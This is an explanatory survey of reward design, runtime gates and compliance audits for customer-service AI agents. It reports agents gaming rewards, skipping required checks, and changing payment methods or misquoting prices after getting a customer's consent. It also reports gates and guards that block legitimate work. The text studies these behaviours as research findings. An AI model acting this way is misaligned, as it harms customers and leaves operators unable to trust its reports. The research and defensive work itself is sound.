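Suppose we keep the channels separate, divide each channel's deviations from its average by that channel's standard deviation, and apply Run B's path score only to the cancellation call. The outcome channel then gives every turn in Run B an advantage of +1. The path channel adds −1.73 to the cancellation call, for a total of −0.73, while the lookups keep their +1. Training would discourage the unconfirmed cancellation and preserve the steps before it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out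 the size of the original penalty, so the designer has to control the penalty's strength by weighting the whole path channel.

Li and Shi trained an agent on a chain of file operations, giving it the same rule scores either at each step or as a single total for the episode. With the single total, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate.

### Why a bonus for asking is riskier than it looks

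*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) works out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, shows how a plain bonus can fail. In his example, a bicycle has to reach a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per step. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going back and forth. This happened in practice to Randløv and Alstrøm, who reported in 1998 that their agent rode in circles around its starting point because they had rewarded it for riding towards the goal but hadn't punished it for riding away.

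Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying for changes in position instead of for steps. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds this reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

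$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total added reward depends only on where the episode began, which the agent can't influence. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states yields a net benefit. He also shows that, for several standard learning algorithms, adding such a reward is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

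A plain bonus for asking, like the tool-call bonus that Fan and colleagues used, is not potential-based, and an agent could collect it by asking needless questions. A potential-based version would set $\Phi$ to 0.2 once the customer has said "yes" to the pending action, and to 0 before that and at the end of the conversation. Without discounting, the agent would gain 0.2 when the customer agrees and lose it at the end. It would earn nothing by asking about the same action a second time.

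But this also removes the reason for adding the bonus, because Runs A and B both total 1 again. If going ahead without asking was the best policy before, it still is. The shaping might help the agent discover sooner that questions prevent mistakes, but it can't make the agent ask when asking wouldn't change the outcome. An operator who wants the customer's "yes" regardless has to change the optimal policy and so give up the guarantee.

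Li and Shi say that the theorem identifies which signals are safe but not which are useful. They give credit for meeting an outstanding requirement, which limits an agent's ability to collect the credit twice, because the requirement is no longer outstanding after the customer's first "yes". Penalties are safer in this respect because an agent can't earn anything by repeating a violation. But an agent can avoid penalties by never attempting a write, so the outcome reward still has to make the attempt worthwhile.

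The guarantee is also of limited use for GRPO because it concerns the best policy, while GRPO's updates depend on normalised differences within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies a setup that treats each step as a separate sample and normalises across all the steps in a group. When every attempt fails, the shaping reward may be almost the only thing that differs between samples, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those differences. The shaping can then dominate training even though it cancels out over the episode.

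### Conditions for a penalty that works

The first of four design rules that Li and Shi draw from their experiments is to penalise a specific, checkable action, never a lack of progress. For the confirmation clause, this means penalising an agent that makes a write without the customer's "yes". Penalising an agent for failing to ask would also punish one that correctly refused a forbidden request and so had nothing to confirm.

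They also insist that the outcome reward must remain the main reason for acting. In a theorem-proving experiment, an agent trained only with a penalty for errors stopped making useful attempts in all three runs.

Li and Shi's third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. A penalty makes the unconfirmed cancellation less likely but doesn't teach the agent what to do instead, so the agent might transfer the customer to a human or apologize. When they removed the credit, the agent learned to comply more slowly and less steadily.

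Finally, the agent must be able to find the compliant action, and the checker must be hard to fool. Li and Shi tested the first condition with a protected file that the agent could write to only after reading an access list and requesting access. If it skipped either step, the write reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even with the rule in its prompt, so a credit for reading it had nothing to reinforce. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. A single scripted demonstration raised success on new instances to 100%. Customer-service agents do sometimes ask for confirmation without training, so this problem should usually be smaller for them. A developer can check by counting how many attempts in a group include a request for confirmation.

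The full recipe includes a few such demonstrations and reduces the path reward once compliance is nearly complete. In the file tasks, keeping the reward high led to bloated, over-cautious episodes. Reducing it makes sense for a lookup that the agent needs anyway. It is less obviously safe for a rule that doesn't affect the outcome, such as getting the customer's "yes". Training on the result alone would again do nothing to maintain that habit, and even a small penalty per question could weaken it.

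Rewarding steps also requires someone to write the rules. Vissa and colleagues tuned each reward by hand, through pilot runs in which the agent learned nothing, exploited the reward or stopped improving early, and they doubt that this approach can cover hundreds of tools. Li and Shi are more optimistic. In their file tasks, the agent learned almost as efficiently when they replaced the hand-written rules with three general ones. These relied on the environment's error codes and on labels for whether a tool reads, changes or verifies data or ends the task. Such labels are enough for a rule like "read before you write", but they can't define what a customer has agreed to.

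### Results on controlled tasks

The main test of RLVP used small system-administration and customer-service tasks with outcome-neutral rules. The agent had to verify a precondition before acting, avoid repeating a request that had just been refused, and read data before changing it. Li and Shi evaluated the agents on task instances that were not used in training. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full recipe broke no rules in close to 100% of episodes, and their task success stayed high. The pattern held for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained agents also took about as many actions as before, so they were not avoiding violations by doing less.

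The training method needed all its parts. With the penalty but without the credit and the demonstrations, only some runs produced agents that both complied and succeeded. An operator who adds only a penalty to an existing reward should therefore not expect the main result.

This is direct evidence for the central claim that training can teach a rule the outcome reward does not enforce. It is less direct evidence about confirmation, because the researchers chose rules that a program could check exactly, and none of the three they name depends on interpreting a customer's reply.

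In a test on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands, Li and Shi penalised destructive commands such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database.

| Qwen3-4B, five runs | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and the difference in success was within the variation between runs. But the model rarely solved these tasks under either reward, so the test can't show whether the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success, as Li and Shi acknowledge. Avoiding a destructive command is also easier to learn than asking a question before a legitimate one, because the agent only has to leave the command out.

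Penalties have failed badly elsewhere. *NormGym* (2026) trained small neural networks to reach goals in a simulated world with unstated social norms. Without penalties, one network completed the task in 100% of episodes on a familiar layout, but did so without breaking the norm in only 6.7%. With a penalty of 20 for breaking a norm and 5 for a collision, against a reward of 10 for each advance towards the goal, task success fell to 10.7%, and success without breaking the norm rose only to 8.0%. A second network did slightly better, with task success falling from 98.3% to 16.0% and success without breaking the norm rising from 8.7% to 12.7%.

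These networks had to infer the norm from experience, while a customer-service agent has the policy in its prompt and often follows it before any training. The penalty was also twice the reward for progress, contrary to Li and Shi's advice to let the outcome drive the agent. Even so, the experiment shows that a correctly detected violation and a large deduction are not enough to teach the required behaviour. On τ-bench's airline desk, none of Li and Shi's rule-based rewards beat the outcome reward on average.

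## The case for enforcing the steps in software

Training can make an agent more likely to ask for a "yes", but it can't guarantee that the agent will ask next time, especially if the request is unlike those in training. People who favour gates conclude that if an operator requires a step before every write, the software that performs the write should enforce it.

Gates also work with models that the operator can't train, such as those rented through an API. When the policy changes, a developer can edit a rule instead of retraining the model. And because a gate blocks unconfirmed cancellations, training doesn't need a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward for completing one.

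Thinker, the gated retail agent described earlier, reports the customer's "yes" itself, so it could presumably pass the gate by reporting a "yes" it never received. Newer designs no longer leave this reporting to the agent.

### Letting the agent draft but not submit

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In its default mode, called mediated submission, the agent can read records, check conditions, prepare drafts and issue notices, but has no tool for the final write.

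Suppose a customer disputes a cash-machine withdrawal. The agent drafts the dispute and asks the customer to confirm it. Each task lists the fields the customer must review, in this case the transaction ID, merchant, amount and reason. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, stores the confirmation with a content hash. This hash is a short code that is computed from the draft and changes if the draft changes. The runtime submits the draft only if the listed fields match what the customer confirmed. If the agent tries to submit the draft itself, the runtime blocks and logs the attempt.

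To test the effect of this control, Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a direct mode, where the agent has the submission tools and must get the confirmation itself. The agent reached the right result about equally often, in 64% of mediated runs and 68% of direct ones. But the share of runs that were both correct and fully compliant fell from 20.8% in the mediated mode to 0.8% in the direct mode.

Most of that drop comes from the scoring rules, which penalise an agent for submitting anything, even though the direct mode requires it to submit. When the researchers removed every submission-related check, the direct mode scored 18.3%, which is not significantly different from 20.8% (p = 0.68).

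Neither comparison isolates the benefit of the gate. The original scoring counts using an available tool as a violation, while the revised scoring ignores whether the customer confirmed the draft, which is the one thing the gate guarantees. Of the 120 direct runs, 9 passed when the researchers dropped only the rule against direct submission, and 22 passed when they also dropped the other submission checks. Some of the 13 extra runs may have included a write that the customer had not properly confirmed, but the totals don't show how many.

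The revised scoring suggests that the gate made little difference to the rest of the procedure. Mediated submission doesn't check whether the agent gave the required notices, made promises it shouldn't have, or established the caller's authority before drafting. In one insurance conversation, the agent corrected its draft, the customer confirmed the new version, and the runtime submitted it, even though the agent had never run the required check on the caller's authority to report the loss.

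### Tying a "yes" to one action

Binding a confirmation means tying it to one exact action, so that a changed action needs a new "yes". With a gate that checks only for an earlier "yes", a customer with two bookings could agree to cancel one and the agent could cancel the other. One way to bind a confirmation is to match the draft's fields against the values the customer confirmed.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties the customer's confirmation more tightly to the write it approves. When the agent proposes a write, a program called the mediator holds the call and composes the confirmation request itself. The request shows the tool's name, all its arguments, and important consequences such as a charge or refund. Only the reply "CONFIRM" authorises the write, and each confirmation permits one execution. Just before the write, the mediator checks that the facts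 behind the approval are still current.

A call's consequences matter because its arguments don't always show them. In one of the paper's examples, a customer pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate and so loses $152. The customer has to approve both the use of the certificate and the loss, but the booking call's arguments include only the certificate.

The graph in the paper's title records what each permission depends on. Some nodes hold what the customer has authorised, such as a price limit. Others hold facts from the company's systems, such as a fare, or values derived from both, such as the payment for a booking. A derived value $v$ counts as authorised according to one of three rules, chosen in advance by the developer:

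$$\text{auth}(v) = \text{avail}(v) \cdot \begin{cases} \prod_{u} \text{auth}(u) & \text{inherit} \\ b(v) \prod_{u} \text{auth}(u) & \text{bounded} \\ q(v) & \text{confirm} \end{cases}$$

Each term is 0 or 1. The term $\text{avail}(v)$ is 1 if the value is up to date, $b(v)$ is 1 if it respects the customer's limit, and $q(v)$ is 1 if the customer has approved this exact value. The product runs over the permissions that $v$ depends on. If a customer allows up to $100 and the fare rises from $80 to $120, the new payment is up to date but not authorised, and the mediator asks about the limit. If the customer is booking for two people, changing one person's date cancels only the permissions that depend on that date.

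This addresses a drawback of strict binding, that it can produce a lot of questions. Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on 936 constructed cases in which permissions or facts changed before a write, with up to four answers available to restore missing permissions. A gate that reused old approvals without checking for changes allowed an unsafe write in 702 cases. A gate that discarded all earlier permissions allowed no unsafe writes, but it ran out of answers before completing any write. The graph allowed no unsafe writes and reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases. These cases test the mechanism with scripted answers and don't show how often real customers change their minds.

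The main test used the τ²-bench airline and retail desks, with three models each attempting every task once. The agents made at least one unsafe write in 75 of 492 attempts without a gate, and in 8 with the graph. With three other guards, tested on the same tasks, the totals were 41, 43 and 45. An unsafe write here means one that broke the policy or lacked proper authorisation, so the improvement isn't due to confirmation alone.

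Two GPT-5.6 Sol reviewers judged each write, and a person settled their disagreements. The researchers hid the method's name, but the mediator's distinctive confirmation message in the conversation probably revealed it.

Binding can also help an agent finish a task. In one airline case, a customer wanted to upgrade a basic economy ticket for $396 and then switch to a nonstop flight, which would return $510. He wanted to approve each step separately. The ungated agent ended the conversation without making either change, while the gated one made both, with a separate "CONFIRM" for each.

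### Checking rules against the whole history

The graph keeps track of permissions, but many of an operator's rules concern the order of events or the contents of a record. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule requiring a lookup before a cancellation could look like this:

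$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{Cancel}(a, r) \wedge \neg\,\text{Opened}(r)$$

Before each action, a monitor collects the relevant facts from the log and applies the rules. One rule denies action $a$ if $a$ would cancel reservation $r$ and the agent has not opened $r$. If any rule denies the action, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can correct the problem and try again.

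Palumbo and colleagues translated the τ²-bench policies into such rules and ran every airline and retail task four times per model, with and without the monitor. The agents had the written policy in both conditions.

| Average success rate | Airline, no monitor | Airline, monitor | Retail, no monitor | Retail, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
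| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The airline gain comes almost entirely from tasks where the monitor intervened. It blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and average success in those combinations rose by 31 percentage points. Averaged over all 150, that is 6.8 points, the same as the overall gain. Gemini did slightly worse on average with the monitor and was less consistent, solving 68% of airline tasks in all four attempts, down from 76%.

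These scores measure final results, which are often the same whether or not the agent gets a "yes" first. Some of the monitor's rules concern consent, but others block actions that would make the final database wrong, such as ineligible cancellations or unrequested bags. The higher success rate is therefore good evidence for enforcing eligibility, but weaker evidence that requiring a "yes" improves results.

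The same paper tested a closer parallel to confirmation, a drug-safety system in which agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels. Without the monitor, agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials, but they never did so with it. Their answers were correct in every trial under both conditions. The monitor increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds because blocked agents had to get approval and retry.

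The monitor's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the recorded facts are accurate, and the rules express what the operator meant. A language model can draft the Datalog from the written policy, but it may leave out or misstate a rule, so someone has to check the draft before using it.

### Checking the customer's details on the server

A gate can require a lookup before a write, but the lookup may return the wrong record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what stops an agent before an irreversible write when two records fit the request. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when there are two reservations under that name.

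Across 36 models, agents acted in 80% of runs when only one record matched. When two records matched and the search returned one of them with a count of two, agents still acted in 54% of runs. When the search listed both, they acted in 20%. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never acted when the search results included a count of two or listed both records. But when the results showed only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another, these models acted in at least 93% of runs.

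No amount of training can fully solve this. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities that an agent acts before asking the user anything, with one matching record and with two. Zhao and colleagues show that

$$|P_1 - P_2| \le d,$$

where $d$ measures how much the information available to the agent differs between the two situations. If a lookup returns the same kind of result in both, $d$ is zero. A reward can then make the agent ask more often in general, but not specifically when there are two records. A path reward for looking first would also give credit to an agent that opened the wrong customer's account.

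The retail desk in τ-bench has a lookup like this. It takes a name and postcode and returns the first customer who matches. No two of the original customers share both, so the match is never ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks and ran 13 models on them. When the lookup returned the other customer, the agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Two newer models made the same mistake in about one conversation in five.

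The researchers then compared four versions of the lookup, using a simulated customer who knew their own street address. The figures average over both orders in which the two customers could appear.

| What the lookup returns | Wrote to the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
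| Every match, with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

In the last version, the server compares the street the customer gives with the stored addresses and returns an account only if one matches. The design guarantees the zeros, because the agent never receives the other account. The completion rate is more informative. It was 66.0% with only one matching customer, so the check had practically no effect on completion in this test. Partly hiding the streets left a privacy problem, because agents often read out the visible part so that the customer could choose. They named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

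The test assumes a truthful customer who remembers the address on file. Anyone else who knew the address would also pass, so a company would still need proper authentication.

### Where gates fail

A gate's effect depends on what happens after it refuses a call. Elkoussy and Perez also used their AgentLTL rules to control running agents. Blocking the offending call and warning the agent raised compliance in five of seven models, but ending the episode was the worst setting for four. After a warning, an agent can still do the missing lookup and finish the task, as Palumbo and colleagues' agents often did, but it can't if the episode has ended.

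Gates can also block legitimate work. Progent, another guard that Wang and colleagues tested, controls which tools an agent may use. On the retail desk, it cut task success from 87.7% to 63.2% with one model and by about 18 and 23 points with the other two. The researchers had to adapt Progent to the benchmark, so it may do better elsewhere. Their own graph reduced success in only one of six settings, from 87.7% to 85.1%.

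*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the least favourable result. Im ran 2,160 episodes on the τ²-bench airline and retail desks with different combinations of three gates. One gate checked the evidence before a write, another asked the agent to correct a rejected write, and the third stopped the episode and handed it to a person. Without gates, agents made a write in 11.1% of episodes although the policy allowed none. Adding gates did not significantly reduce this rate.

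Im traced some of the episodes and found a likely cause. The gates worked from a summary of the evidence that left out the order's status and whether the customer had been authenticated, so they rejected valid requests. That explains the wrongful rejections better than it explains the forbidden writes that got through. The retail desk also had little room for improvement, since only 0.8% of its ungated episodes contained a forbidden write, compared with 19.3% on the airline desk. The experiment shows that a gate with incomplete information can cause refusals without making the agent safer, but it doesn't show that gates in general are ineffective.

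Even a gate with the right information can't ensure that the customer understood the action. In one airline conversation recorded by Wang and colleagues, an ungated agent wrongly treated an uninsured economy booking as still within its 24-hour refund window. The customer agreed to cancel, believing that a full refund was available. Because the customer had confirmed the cancellation of the right booking, a gate that checked only for confirmation would have allowed the write. An eligibility rule would have blocked it, because the booking met none of the conditions for cancellation.

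Binding doesn't help in Run C either, because the customer carelessly approved cancelling the wrong booking and the cancellation exactly matches that approval. A confirmation request from the mediator that showed the flight's date and destination might help by giving the customer another chance to notice the mistake, but only if the customer read it.

### What remains for training

With a gate in place, training can focus on what the gate doesn't cover, such as finding out what the customer wants, explaining the action accurately, and recovering from a refusal. There is still plenty to improve, because GPT-5.4 often reached the right result in the mediated runs while breaking some other rule.

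A gate also makes a final-state reward favour confirmation, without any path reward. An agent that never gets a "yes" can't complete the write, so it scores 0 even if its plan was right.

Enforcing the steps in software may still not teach the agent to ask first. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed. In two, the agent asks and then makes the call. In the other two, it makes the call, gets a refusal, asks, and tries again. If nothing penalises the refused call, all four attempts get the same reward and the agent learns nothing about the order. If the extra turn lowers the reward from 1 to 0.99, the attempts that ask first get a GRPO advantage of +0.005 before division by the standard deviation, or +1 after it.

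The effect could reverse if the mediator asks the customer to confirm. An agent that also asks adds a turn, and the customer gets the same question twice. A final-state reward with a small penalty per turn would then train the agent to skip the question and go straight to the call. This would be harmless while the mediator was in place, but a problem if the operator later removed it or used the model somewhere without one.

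An operator could reduce this risk by penalising refused calls during training. Li and Shi's rule engine scores an action before it takes effect, so the same check could both block an unconfirmed write and penalise the agent for attempting it.

The drug-safety test shows why a gate alone may not change an agent's habits. The monitor blocked 40 attempts to read labels without approval, the same as the number of unauthorised reads in the trials without the monitor. The agents got approval after each refusal, but every session required a new approval, and they kept trying without one. They weren't being trained, so we can't infer from this what a model would learn from repeated refusals.

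The other gate experiments described here also don't show whether a model trained behind a gate would still ask for confirmation once the gate is removed. Yu, Wang, Palumbo and their colleagues all tested existing models rather than training one behind a gate. Before relaxing a gate, an operator could check by switching it off in simulation and counting the unconfirmed writes.

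## How often a correct result hides a skipped step

The case for path rewards and gates depends partly on how often an agent gets the right result but skips a required step, as in Run B. If this is rare, a final-state reward seldom reinforces the shortcut. Audits of customer-service agents give rates from 8% to 80%, but they count different things, and much of what they count does not involve a lookup or a confirmation.

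### Violations behind a full reward

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail desks, with four attempts at each task and GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 then judged each transcript, with the policy and the task's expected result at hand. It looked for six kinds of failure:

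- The agent took an action or decision that the policy forbids, or missed a required check.
- It misstated the policy.
- It misreported what a tool had returned.
- It claimed an action it hadn't taken, or took one it didn't mention.
- It ignored or misread the customer's wishes.
- It left a direct question unanswered without explaining why.

A run is a "corrupt success" if it earned the full reward but failed on any of the six. The last column below is the share of successes that were corrupt.

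| Model and desk | Success rate | Success with no violation | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

GPT-5 did best, although it was also the judge. It solved only 24% of retail tasks in all four attempts without a violation, compared with 58% when only the result counted. Counting violations also changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral had the higher success rate but Kimi had more successes without a violation.

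Skipped steps are only part of this total. "Missing required check" is one of three error codes under policy compliance, alongside forbidden actions and forbidden decisions, and Cao and colleagues give no separate count for it. They manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes at the airline desk and found a policy-compliance failure in 50, so the missing-check code can apply to at most 50 of them.

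For GPT-5, the review covered 32 cases and upheld 30. In the other two, the judge had blamed the agent for something the simulation did. The table shows what went wrong across the 32, with some cases counted more than once.

| Failure in GPT-5's airline successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Broke the policy, for example by offering unauthorised compensation or transferring a customer needlessly | 13 |
| Misstated the policy, such as what the insurance covers | 11 |
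| Didn't carry out a transfer or cancellation the customer had confirmed | 7 |
| Transferred the customer without answering a question | 4 |
| Gave wrong data, such as a fare | 2 |

Even if all 13 policy failures were missed checks, they would be about 11% of GPT-5's roughly 120 airline successes. Most of the examples given for them involve what the agent offered or did rather than what it failed to check, which suggests that the true share is lower.

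In one of these cases, the agent did the lookup but ignored the result. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 opened her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human with a summary that called her a Gold member. A path reward for opening the profile would have credited this run.

Kimi got a full reward without opening the right record. A customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opened three of his five bookings, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one he meant, and transferred him because he had already flown part of that trip. The policy forbade cancelling the correct booking anyway, so the expected result was an unchanged database.

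Both runs show a weakness of the database check in tasks where the agent should change nothing. The check passes an agent that establishes why the request is forbidden, but also one that gets the facts wrong and gives up.

### A "yes" to something else

In several of the airline cases in *Beyond Task Completion*, the agent got a "yes" from the customer and then did something the customer hadn't agreed to. In one, a customer confirmed a flight change with the refund going to a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, so the agent, Kimi, sent the $414 to his gift card without asking him. The task's target state specified the gift card, and the run earned the full reward. Kimi made the same switch in another run, with a refund of $2,580. It had also told that customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., so the flight details he approved were wrong.

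In Mistral's clearest failure, the agent skipped a lookup and asked the customer a misleading question. The customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. Without looking up the economy fare, the agent told him the difference was $69, and he agreed to pay it. The upgrade cost $209. The final database still matched the target because the customer had the right cabin and had paid with the right gift card.

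A program that checks only for a "yes" before the write would pass all three runs. A gate that requires the confirmation to match the call's arguments would catch the changed payment method. It could still miss the price, because the upgrade call includes the cabin and the payment method but not the amount.

In another Kimi case, the agent took an action the customer hadn't explicitly confirmed. That makes at least four confirmation failures among the 131 corrupt airline successes, or about 3%. The true number may be higher, because this count comes from the published case descriptions, which cover only some of the cases in detail.

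### Counting missing lookups by program

A program can search for missing lookups without judging the whole conversation. *Near-miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Im cites it as finding that 8 to 17% of state-changing calls on the τ²-bench airline desk were hidden policy violations, even though the final state was correct.

*PolicyGuide* (2026), which adopts the measure, explains how it works. The auditor takes the runs that reached the right result and lists every write that went through, leaving out blocked calls and calls that returned an error. A set of guards, derived from the written policy and fixed in advance, specifies which lookups each write needs. If the log lacks even one of them before the write, that write is a near miss:

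$$\text{near-miss rate} = \frac{\text{writes in passing runs that lack a required earlier lookup}}{\text{all completed writes in passing runs}}$$

Cancelling an eligible booking without opening it counts as a near miss. Run B does not count as one, because the agent opened both bookings and the measure does not include whether the customer said "yes".

In the *PolicyGuide* tests, an ordinary agent that alternated between reasoning and tool calls had a near-miss rate of 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. With a guard called PolicyGuard, the rates were 32.5% and 47.3%, so adding a guard did not necessarily make the agent do the required lookups. The paper's own system, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, lowered the rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. All three had a rate of zero on telecom tasks, but *PolicyGuide* warns that the telecom check is too easy to pass for those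 zeros to mean much.

These are the most relevant figures for lookups, and the retail rate is very high. But a missing call doesn't prove that the agent was guessing, since another tool may have returned the same fact. The measure can also miss failures, such as when the agent did the lookup but still called a regular member "Gold".

A benchmark's score can include checks on procedure. SOPBench (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures. According to Yu and colleagues, its programs check whether each action was permissible, whether the database ended in the right state, and whether the agent completed the procedure. If the procedure includes an eligibility check, an agent that skips it and cancels an eligible booking can pass on permissibility and database state but fail on completeness. SOPBench also reports cases where the agent reached the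 right outcome through the wrong procedure.

The monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built is a less direct measure. In 1,368 retail trials, it blocked at least one action in 72 of the 342 task-model combinations (21%). Across the airline and retail desks, it blocked actions for reasons including missing verification or consent, ineligible requests, wrong refund details and incomplete lists of items.

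Some of the blocked actions would have spoiled the result, so that 21% isn't a rate of hidden violations. Average success in those 72 combinations was 8.3 percentage points higher with the monitor than without it. The drug-safety test described earlier is a clearer example of hidden violations, because every trial without the monitor gave a correct answer but made at least one unapproved read.

### Regulated procedures

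The 80% figure comes from CXBench, the benchmark of regulated customer service described earlier. Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each of its 120 tasks. Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right result, but only 116 of those also passed every procedural check. The other 466, called "false-passes", make up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of the runs with a correct result. The false-pass share of correct runs ranged from 68% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for GPT-4o mini.

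Skipped confirmations can explain almost none of this, because the runtime submitted a draft only after the customer had confirmed it. The benchmark's other requirements include giving legally required notices, avoiding unsupported promises, and taking certain steps in order. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give an address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice produces a false pass.

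Fixed rules checked some requirements, and a language-model judge checked those that depend on wording. The judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, the fixed rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Notices and promises therefore probably account for many of the failures, but the exact share is unknown because Yu and colleagues don't break the total down by type of requirement.

One lookup rule on insurance tasks requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a loss. Agents broke this rule in 47 false-passes, about 10% of the total, by skipping a step or taking the steps in the wrong order. The rule comes from the workflow of the institutions the benchmark imitates, and the cited regulations don't explicitly prescribe it. In some of the 47 runs, agents also broke other rules.

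### Why the rates differ

| Audit | What counts as a violation | What decides | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues, as cited by Im | Hidden policy violation, such as a missing lookup | Guards derived from the policy | State-changing airline calls | 8–17% |
| *PolicyGuide*, ordinary agent | Missing lookup | Guards derived from the policy | Writes in successful runs | 25% airline, 48% retail |
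| Cao and colleagues | Any of six failures | Language-model judge | Successful runs | 27–78% |
| Yu and colleagues | Any procedural rule for the task | Fixed rules and a judge | Successful runs | 80% |

The share of runs with a violation depends heavily on the number of rules. Suppose an agent follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others. It breaks at least one rule in 5% of runs with one rule, 26% with six, and 64% with twenty. Real violations tend to occur together, so the increase would be smaller in practice. But if an audit fails a run for any single breach, its failure rate will rise as rules are added, even if the agent behaves no worse.

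How often a correct result hides a skipped step also depends on which rules are checked. In CXBench's banking tasks, agents reached the right result in 94% of runs but passed both checks in 6%. In telecommunications, the figures were 67% and 26%. Removing just the insurance ordering rule would raise one model's fully compliant runs from 18 to 24 out of 120.

A program and a language-model judge can also score the same run differently because they use different evidence. When Im had a judge read τ²-bench transcripts, its verdict matched the benchmark's own score in only 56.2% of 2,160 episodes.

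The same evidence gives different rates depending on the denominator. GPT-5's corrupt airline successes are 16% of all its runs and 27% of its successful ones. Rates per write are harder to compare with rates per run, because the conversion depends on how the missing lookups are spread across runs. If every successful run contained two writes and a quarter of all writes lacked a lookup, the share of runs with a missing lookup could be anywhere from 25%, if both writes in each affected run lacked one, to 50%, if only one did.

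For reinforcement learning, the most useful figure would be the share of *rewarded* attempts at the same task that skip the step. It determines how often a path reward has anything to compare. Let $s$ be that share, and suppose the agent makes four successful attempts that are independent of each other. The chance that some include the step and some skip it is

$$1 - s^4 - (1-s)^4.$$

With $s = 0.25$, about 68% of such groups are mixed, so a path reward can often favour the attempts that include the step, but with $s = 0.05$ only 19% are mixed. If every attempt skips the step, as in the drug-safety trials, no group is mixed, and the agent would first need something like the scripted demonstrations that Li and Shi used.

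### Harmless and misjudged violations

On review, Cao and colleagues rejected 7 of the 131 airline cases their judge had flagged. In some, the judge had treated equivalent phrases, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as a contradiction. A defender of final-state rewards could cite these errors, but removing the 7 cases makes little difference to the rates. However, the researchers were checking their own judge, and they reviewed only the successes it had flagged. Any violations it missed would raise the rates.

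The stronger reply is that many of the violations were trivial. The six-part test fails a run completely for any violation, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades, the run counted as corrupt. So did a run in which Mistral got consent for $69 and charged $209. An operator would care much more about the second mistake, and the paper suggests weighting violations by risk.

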